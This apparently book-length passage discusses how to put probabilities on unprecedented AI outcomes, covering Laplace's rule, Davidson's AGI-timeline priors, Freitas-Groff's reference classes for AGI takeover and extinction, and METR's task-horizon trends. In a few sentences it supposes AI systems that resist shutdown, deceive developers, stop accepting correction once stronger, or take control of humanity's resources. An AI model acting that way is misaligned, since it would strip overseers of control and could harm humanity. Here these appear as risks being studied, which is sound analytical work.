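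The formula from Ord and colleagues does apply to AI, and it affects pessimists and skeptics differently. Suppose a pessimist's argument implies a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and a skeptic's implies one in a million. Each thinks their own argument is 90 percent likely to be sound, and each would put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent if the argument were unsound. The pessimist's overall estimate falls from 99 percent to about 90 percent. The skeptic's rises to about 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times what the argument implied. A theoretical argument with a 10 percent chance of being wrong can't by itself justify an estimate of one in a million, though someone can still reasonably believe that the risk from AI is very low.

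### Predicting a direction without a date

Narayanan and Kapoor object that asteroids are a "purely physical system", whereas the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance, and it isn't clear how to model those mathematically. Lucas's argument supports their objection. Unlike asteroids, companies and governments change course in response to forecasts. A warning about AI might lead them to slow down, or to speed up for fear that a rival will overtake them. A causal model of AI that left out these reactions would repeat the mistake that Lucas criticized.

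The history of the bomb supports them too. Nuclear physics could show that a bomb was possible, but not that the United States would spend about two billion dollars building one during a world war. Without the war, the first bomb might have come many years later.

Yudkowsky replies that people can often predict a direction, or what is possible, when they can't predict dates or amounts. For example, signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks it should be physically possible to build minds that think a million times as fast as people. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd to expect it to need the usual 18 months to develop the next generation of chips, even if nobody can say how long it would need.

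Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about economic growth in a similar way. Hanson looked at four earlier jumps in the speed of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He suggested that after the next jump the economy would double every week to every month, mainly because people would copy human minds onto computers. Yudkowsky expected faster, larger and better-designed minds to matter much more than extra copies, so he thought growth would be faster than Hanson estimated. He admitted that his own model was too vague for him to give a better number.

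A predicted direction is reliable only if nothing stronger pushes the other way. A mind that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for builders to finish a chip factory and for experiments to run. Yudkowsky explicitly limits his million-fold figure to thinking that doesn't wait on the outside world. Knowing that something is possible is also of limited use to a government, which has to choose which of many possible dangers to prepare for.

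But a causal model is more useful than a bare possibility, because it breaks an event that nobody can observe yet into steps that may be testable. In early 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn found that uranium released about two neutrons for each nucleus that split. That removed the main doubt behind Fermi's 10 percent, more than six years before the first bomb. Researchers can likewise test whether today's AI systems resist being switched off or learn aims that their developers didn't intend. Those results are harder to interpret than Szilard's, because a neutron behaves the same way in a small piece of uranium as in a bomb, while an AI system that accepts correction when it is weaker than its developers may not do so when it is stronger.

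## Giving a number to an event that has never occurred

Forecasters often have neither a close reference class nor a causal model they trust. But they usually know roughly how many chances the event has had to happen without happening. Statisticians have several rules for turning such a record into a probability. The rules are simple to apply, so most of the disagreement is about their assumptions.

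### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The observed frequency of failures is zero, but someone who has seen only three sunrises shouldn't be certain of a fourth.

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success. He also assumed that, before any trials, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is a uniform *prior*, a prior being the probability someone gives to an event before counting the evidence at hand. Now suppose the event fails to occur in n trials. If the chance of success is p, the probability of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ, so small values of p become more credible and large ones less. After rescaling to make the total equal 1, the updated distribution is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of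 success on the next trial is the average value of p:

∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

The *rule of succession* can be used to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. By this rule, a rocket that has flown 50 times without exploding has a 1 in 52 chance of exploding on its next flight, or about 2 percent. The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the frequency of failures.

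The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), found by multiplying together the chances of failure on each trial and subtracting the product from 1. For example, the United States and Russia (at first the Soviet Union) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in the 77 years since then nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. If each year is a trial, the rule gives such a war a 1 in 79 chance next year, and a 10 in 88 chance, or 11 percent, over the next ten years.

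### The rule of three

Engineers often want to know how high the true failure rate could be when no failure has occurred. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

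The space shuttle had flown 24 times without an accident before Challenger's last launch. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 8. Supporting NASA management's figure of 1 in 100,000 from flight records alone would have required about 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for 820 years.

Both rules assume that the trials are alike, which is doubtful for nuclear war, since 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995. For human extinction, the count of past events is also bound to be zero, however high the risk has been, because nobody would be around to count one. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a rocket's record of launches without failure.

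### Types that nobody has seen yet

While breaking German codes during the Second World War, Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good needed to estimate the chance of meeting something that wasn't in their records. Their estimate, which Good published in 1953, is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose investigators have a file of 200 accidents sorted by cause, and 12 of the causes appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next accident will have a cause that isn't in the file is 12 in 200, or 6 percent. The reasoning is that if the file were shuffled, the last accident in it would have a new cause only if that cause appeared nowhere else in the file, which is true of 12 of the 200 accidents.

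This gives a number to something nobody can describe, but the number depends on how the investigators classify the accidents. If they split "engine failure" into forty kinds, more causes will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If they give every accident its own category, the estimate will rise to 100 percent.

In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan adapted Laplace's rule for cases where nobody can list the possible types in advance, but he didn't explain why his version was right. The statistician Sandy Zabell gave a justification in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992). In the simplest rules of this kind, the chance that the next observation is a new type is θ/(n + θ), where n is the number of observations so far and θ is a number someone has to choose. After 200 accidents, the chance that the next one has a new cause is 0.5 percent if θ is 1 and 4.8 percent if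 θ is 10.

### A prior for artificial general intelligence

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied Laplace's approach to the question of when someone would build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asked what this person should have believed by 2021 about when AGI would be built.

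By the end of 2020, attempts to build AGI had failed for 64 years. Laplace's rule gives a 16 in 81 chance, or about 20 percent, that AGI will arrive in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high. A uniform prior implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83 percent with two-year trials and rising to 99 percent with monthly ones. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a group that tracks AI progress, makes the same two criticisms. The length of a trial matters much less after 64 years of failure, since monthly trials still give about 20 percent by 2036. But the high starting probability still inflates the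 result, because under a uniform prior the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year.

Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the *first-trial probability*, f, which is the chance of success on the first trial. His usual prior, written Beta(1, β), acts as if the record already contained one imaginary success and β imaginary failures. The first-trial probability is then 1/(1 + β), so β = 1/f − 1. Each real failure adds one to the imaginary ones, and after n of them the chance of success within the next m trials is

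m/(β + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and β is 1. Davidson preferred an f of about 1/300, which makes β 299 and the probability 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent.

With this prior, the failures make little difference. After 64 of them, the chance of success in the next year has fallen only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. With an f of 1/1,000, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.5 percent, and it would have been 1.6 percent if nobody had ever tried. So the failures since 1956 aren't enough to justify thinking that AGI is very unlikely soon. A person who thinks so must also have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

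Almost everything therefore depends on f, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | above 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 | most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
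| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

He listed 11 achievements for the top row, which took a median of 75 years. Since he had picked successes, he lowered his estimate to allow for fields that failed. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The reference class problem remains, because the choice of class now determines f.

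### What counts as a trial

The forecaster also has to decide when the trials began. If each calendar year is one trial, Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 vary with the start date as follows.

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.22% |
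| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.20% |

The argument for starting in 5000 BC is that people have always tried to save themselves work. But a year in the Bronze Age was much less likely to produce AGI than a year in the 21st century. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials. With an f of 1/300, the estimate then rose back to about 3 percent.

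Davidson made a similar correction for the recent growth of AI research, this time defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI. He assumed that research effort usually grows by 4.3 percent a year, and set f so that a field growing at that rate would get the same estimate as before. But AI research had been growing by about 11 percent a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 failures become about 159, the 16 years ahead become about 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent.

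A trial can also be an increase in the computing power that developers use for their largest training run. Davidson expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. His estimate was 7 percent if the largest run that year cost $100 million and 13 percent if it cost $100 billion. He also tried versions that used his colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and Cotra's figure for evolution. Some of these versions start counting trials much later. Together they brought his central estimate for trials based on computing power to 15 percent.

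Davidson's central estimates from the same history were therefore 4, 8 and 15 percent. He gave each way of counting a starting weight of 30 percent and put the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights for how well each had predicted the lack of AGI by 2020, following the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose you trusted two models equally, and one implied an 80 percent chance of AGI by now and the other 1 percent. The lack of AGI should lower your trust in the first from 50 percent to about 17 percent. Davidson's overall estimate was 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent depending on the inputs, and 20 percent by 2100.

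### Since 2021

Computing power has grown much faster than Davidson's cautious assumption. The largest training run he knew of was for OpenAI's GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Davidson's $100 million run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶, so developers had nearly reached that level eleven years early. They did so partly by spending more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

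No AI system yet does virtually every cognitive task as well as any human for the same money, so under Davidson's method all this growth counts as more failed trials. With calendar years as the trials and an f of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is now 10/379, or 2.6 percent, down from 4.2 percent. Davidson calculated that his overall estimate would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 percent if nobody had built AGI by 2025.

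Davidson's estimate has dropped by almost half while AI systems became far more capable, because the person in isolation never hears about the improvements. He left this evidence out deliberately, and warned in 2021 that doing so made his near-term estimates too high, since the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the omission more likely makes them too low.

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to account for the evidence that was set aside. A probability of 4.6 percent means odds of about 1 to 21. Suppose you think the progress since 2020 was five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it was otherwise. The odds become 5 to 21, a probability of about 19 percent. If you think it was twenty times as likely, the probability is about 49 percent. People can reasonably disagree about that factor, and it matters more than most of the choices in Davidson's report.

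In December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had held bad views about when advanced AI would arrive and had let them control its funding, and he invited readers to correct him. Davidson's 8 percent can't show whether Yudkowsky is right, because 2036 is still ten years away and Davidson never meant the number as a final forecast. But a funder who used it as one would have made the mistake Davidson warned against.

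### Pooling reference classes for catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction and for the share of humanity's resources it would control. His estimates of the chance of extinction over fifty years varied enormously, both within and between classes.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
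|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly arrived, more capable one | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0% | 59% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

He weighted estimates equally by default, but gave less weight to those that largely repeated each other and more to those that seemed especially relevant. Among the classes, he gave the most weight to new species, then to other proposed causes of extinction, and far less to the rest.

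The species class shows how much judgment this takes. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths and giant sloths) died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a more capable species, the estimate is 50 percent. But chimpanzees and gorillas are also intelligent, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows they haven't driven anything extinct. Dividing by the eight species of great ape gives 6 percent, and dividing by about 450 species of primate gives 0.1 percent. The estimates therefore differ 450-fold, though they all start from the same extinction rate. Which is best depends on whether an AGI would be to people as humans were to mammoths or as a new species of monkey is to its neighbors, and we can't learn that from the fossil record.

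No threatening invention has wiped out humanity, so this class also has a count of zero. Freitas-Groff added half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record, which gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless inventions. His highest figure corresponds to a count of about 7 broad categories of invention and his lowest to about 81 individual inventions, so grouping the same history differently changes the estimate tenfold.

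He then averaged the classes in two ways, and the choice of method mattered even more. The ordinary average over fifty years was 3.8 percent, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, was 0.03 percent. A geometric mean gives much more weight to very low estimates. For estimates of 10 percent and 0.1 percent, the ordinary average is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is about 1 percent.

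The ordinary average is better justified if the weights express how likely each class is to be the right guide. If there is an even chance that the true risk is 10 percent or 0.1 percent, the overall probability is about 5 percent, and someone betting at the geometric mean of 1 percent would expect to lose money. A geometric mean makes more sense for combining the opinions of several people who have each weighed the evidence.

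Freitas-Groff concluded that reasonable ways of combining the reference classes give a prior probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction from AGI by 2070. He thinks this is high enough to justify concern, though most of the classes don't support a probability above 50 percent.

Freitas-Groff's figures for AI control of resources are higher than those for extinction, ranging from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. They come from data such as the share of land that humans use, the share of the economy that governments and companies control, and the share of work that machines could automate. Humans have taken over much of the planet without exterminating most other species, so it makes sense that control comes out more likely than extinction. Control wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because AI could control a great deal and leave people better off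 if people decided how it used the resources. Freitas-Groff expects the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes people permanently losing power, to lie between the two sets of figures.

He answers the complaint that this is reference class tennis by saying that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone very worried about extinction, for instance, is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. This helps people find where they disagree, though it doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that none of these classes is good evidence about losing control of AI, and a weighted average of weak evidence can still be weak.

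### Can ignorance produce a probability?

In a LessWrong comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a reader objected more bluntly to Davidson's method. The reader wrote that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability that bears on all later trials, and called the result "useless". Researchers in 1956 were starting a long project in which each stage depended on earlier ones, so success in 1957 was practically impossible.

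Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic, and he tested whether this matters. He built versions of his model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the early years much less likely. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. But these estimates don't use any information about how many achievements remain. They would be far lower if we knew that three unrelated ones were still missing after 64 years.

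Another worry is that the method would give a respectable probability to anything people have tried and failed to do, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson would answer that alchemists had been trying for many centuries, that hardly anyone works on it now, and that it is much more likely to be impossible, since no example exists, whereas the human brain is an example of general intelligence. This is a good answer, but it relies on some knowledge of chemistry and brains, without which the formula can't distinguish a feasible technology from an impossible one.

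Robin Hanson, who reviewed the report before publication, observed in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that readers can find all the assumptions of an ideal mathematical paper in its abstract and introduction, but have to search for those of less ideal papers. This matters here because the algebra is trivial and the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

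### Outcomes missing from the list

"AGI by 2036" describes a specific event. The Good-Turing estimate and Zabell's rule give a probability even to "something not on the list", but they provide no way to divide that probability among the things the phrase might cover.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the first serious AI disaster will be of a kind nobody has described. That estimate is a reason to keep money in reserve and to be able to shut systems down quickly. But the regulator can't use it to work out how many people such a disaster would kill, or which safeguard would prevent it.

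A probability reserved for "a mechanism that nobody has thought of" is also hard to update. Bayes' rule requires knowing how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If a model behaves oddly in a test, a researcher can estimate how likely that would be if the model were trying to deceive its developers, or if the test had a bug, but not if the cause were a mechanism nobody has thought of. When someone does think of the mechanism, they have to give it a probability and adjust the existing ones. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed keeping the old outcomes in the same proportions, so that one that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. But their rule doesn't determine the new outcome's probability. Formal priors therefore don't answer the argument from radical uncertainty when the possible outcomes are themselves in doubt.

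### Assumptions that people can argue about

Defenders of these methods mostly accept that the numbers depend on the assumptions, and recommend showing how. *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics: my reactions to Cox and Mayo* (2012), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, advises repeating the analysis with several reasonable priors and reporting how much the conclusions change. Davidson did this at length and also published a tool that lets readers enter their own inputs.

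The method is useful even to people who reject his inputs, because they can work backwards from a forecast to the prior it implies. Suppose someone in 2020 had put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.1 percent, based only on the years of failure since 1956. Solving 16/(β + 64 + 16) = 0.001 gives a β of 15,920. To be consistent, this person would have had to believe in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 15,000 years. They may have had a good reason to believe that, but they would need to state it.

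No choice of f produces a probability of 50 percent, because even with β close to zero the formula gives at most 16/80, or 20 percent. Someone who believed in 2020 that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2036 must have been relying on evidence that the formula leaves out, such as how quickly AI systems were improving.

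## Whether measured trends hold at levels never reached

Davidson's imaginary forecaster isn't told how quickly AI systems are improving, but real forecasters can measure it. Until the spring of 2026, no public AI system was known to complete four out of five software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. When one did, researchers already had years of measurements showing that the length of tasks AI systems could complete kept doubling. So a new level can be unprecedented even when the trend leading up to it is well measured.

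The positions described so far first divide over whether a trend will continue past the levels already measured. Someone who counts only past occurrences of an event has no cases to use if the level has never been reached. Extending the trend avoids this problem by using earlier doublings as the reference class for the next one. Yudkowsky, following Lucas, would say that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction from AI but accept that people can usefully forecast test scores.

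### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's *loss* fell smoothly as they used more computing power. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and is the logarithmic score described earlier with its sign reversed. It was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much computing power cut it by about 11 percent. Developers have since made their training runs much larger. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed four ways of improving models that he had expected in early 2025 to keep working: training on more text, rewarding models for good answers (*reinforcement learning*), giving them more time to think, and building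 software that lets them act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026. That is good evidence that extra resources still improve models, though it doesn't test the 2020 formula directly.

A smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee smooth gains in a particular skill. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most skills affect only a little of it. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It will finish the task on about 1 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step it finishes 12 percent, at 95 percent it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. A researcher who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no successes for a long time and then a sudden jump, though the model had been improving steadily.

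Skills also improve at different rates. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Anyone forecasting a particular skill therefore needs a series of measurements of that skill.

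### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known series of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has each AI model try every task six times, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

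P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50 percent *time horizon*. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which P equals 0.8, which works out as h divided by 4^(1/β).

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80 percent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. Both horizons describe how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works. Models that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person would.

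METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR says the 80 percent horizon has followed a very similar trend. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

### Two doubling times, two forecasts

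On April 20, 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. That day the Forecasting Research Institute began the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey, and asked how high the figure would be by the end of the year. There were about 8.4 months left, so a doubling time of d months gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4/d) hours

A seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours, and a four-month doubling time gives 6.4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Todd, who is also on the panel, predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9. The experts' median matches the seven-month trend, though they may not have used that trend to make their forecasts.

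Estimates for other periods fall in between. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August.

| Stretch of data | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (METR) | 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 2024 (ryan_greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 hours |
| January to August 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | 135 days | 5.6 hours |
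| 2024 (METR's possible faster rate) | 4 months | 6.4 hours |

The two estimates of the doubling time for 2024 differ by two months because only a few leading models come out in a year, too few for a precise estimate.

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart. Its 80 percent horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, so in less than three weeks the figure had nearly reached what the median expert expected by the end of December. From that starting point, the slow trend gives 6.7 hours by the end of the year, more than the fast trend gave in April, and the fast trend gives 12 hours. The starting point mattered about as much as the doubling time. METR often takes weeks or months to measure a new model and skips some, so the latest point on its chart may already be out of date.

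METR hadn't added a newer model to that chart by the start of September. In November it published an update that used longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, and the 80 percent horizon is still about a fifth as long, the 80 percent horizon would be around eight hours. This is a rough conversion between two sets of tasks, but it would put Todd much closer than the median expert.

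Choosing which stretch of data to use for a trend means choosing a reference class. The seven-month trend includes every doubling since 2019, while the four-month trend includes only recent ones. Feynman faced the same choice between all rockets and mature rockets. A longer record has more cases, but some come from models that developers built quite differently.

Forecasters can't tell from the data which stretch to use, but knowing why progress sped up would help. One likely cause is reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In early 2025, this explanation gave forecasters reason to expect the fast trend to continue for a while and then end, because developers can increase their spending on one method faster than their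 total spending only until that method takes up most of the budget.

The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Even the slow trend, extended from April's 1.5 hours, reaches eight hours in September 2027. The experts' median for the end of 2026, 3.4 hours, continues the old trend, but going from there to eight hours in 2030 would mean one doubling about every two and a half to three years. Their forecasts therefore imply that the trend will soon slow sharply. They may have good reasons to expect that, such as limits on chips or money, but no stretch of METR's data contains such a slowdown.

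### Splitting the difference

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors and now works at METR, made a similar forecast in January 2026, when the best model had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She put her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. A four-month doubling time would have given about 37 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if horizons that long could still be measured.

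Todd describes the same mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its old pace, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. The faster trend lasted, and he thinks he should also have given more weight to further acceleration.

Averaging the two trends is reasonable when you don't know which will hold, but giving both numbers and a probability for each is more informative. If you think each trend has a 50 percent chance, the average of 3.4 and 6.4 hours is 4.9 hours, which will be wrong if either trend holds. (Averaging the doubling times instead gives 5.5 months and only 4.3 hours, because growth is exponential.) Forecasts on several questions will tend to miss in the same direction, since they all depend on which trend holds. Todd's low forecasts are therefore closer to one mistake than to several independent ones,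 and don't by themselves show that he would underestimate the next few years.

Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that a test score's rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, because both double the score. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has gone from 2 to 4 percent will go to 8 and then 16, rather than to 6 as a steady gain of two points would imply.

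That rule works only for low scores, because a score of 60 percent can't double. A common solution is to double the odds instead, which raises 2 percent to about 4, 10 to 18, 50 to 67, and 90 to 95. Steady improvement by this measure looks slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top, so a score that levels off near 100 percent doesn't show that models have stopped improving. Task length has no maximum, so it avoids this problem, but METR's supply of long tasks is limited.

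### When the test wears out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind its chart. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models can do almost all of it. Few tasks are left to separate one strong model from another, and the human times for those tasks are often guesses. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the set. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the faster rate.

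The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. But METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, which would change the estimated doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule this out.

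Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's paper, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. So models were probably crossing some of this easy stretch in 2024, when METR first noticed a possible speed-up, and forecasters at the time had some reason to doubt that the speed-up would last. But the easy stretch can't explain the later growth from 2 hours to 12, because difficulty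 does rise with length in that range.

The measure itself may also lose its meaning. Cotra points out that a team can divide up most projects that take months, but can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But this possibility means a forecast of a "one-year horizon" could be hard to check even if AI progress continued at the same rate.

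### When the causes change

METR found that exponential growth fits its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It didn't try fitting an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and tiny differences in the early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. So the trend is no evidence against a ceiling, and forecasters can't use it to estimate how high the ceiling is. For that, they need to know which inputs progress depends on and how much more of them developers can get.

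A change in causes can also speed up a trend. Yudkowsky's example was computers that design their own successors, and something like this may have begun. In November 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main result that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away.

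Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also notes that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way.

Davidson takes a middle position in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He writes that AI research is much closer to full automation than he had thought. Some economists had argued that more or better researchers would hardly help without more computing power for experiments, and he thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of that view. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, especially if some new methods work only in ever larger training runs. Part of the recent speed-up also came from reinforcement learning, which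 brought more progress for the same effort. So whether the next few years are faster or slower than the trend depends on factors the trend doesn't measure.

### From tests to work

Even if the trend continues, an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do everyone's job, as METR itself warns. METR measures how long the tasks take people who are new to the project, and they are slower than someone who knows it well. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and unlike most work, they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

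METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the researchers didn't consider any of the tests useful. The newest models still did better than those of a year before, moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", as Newsroom America reports.

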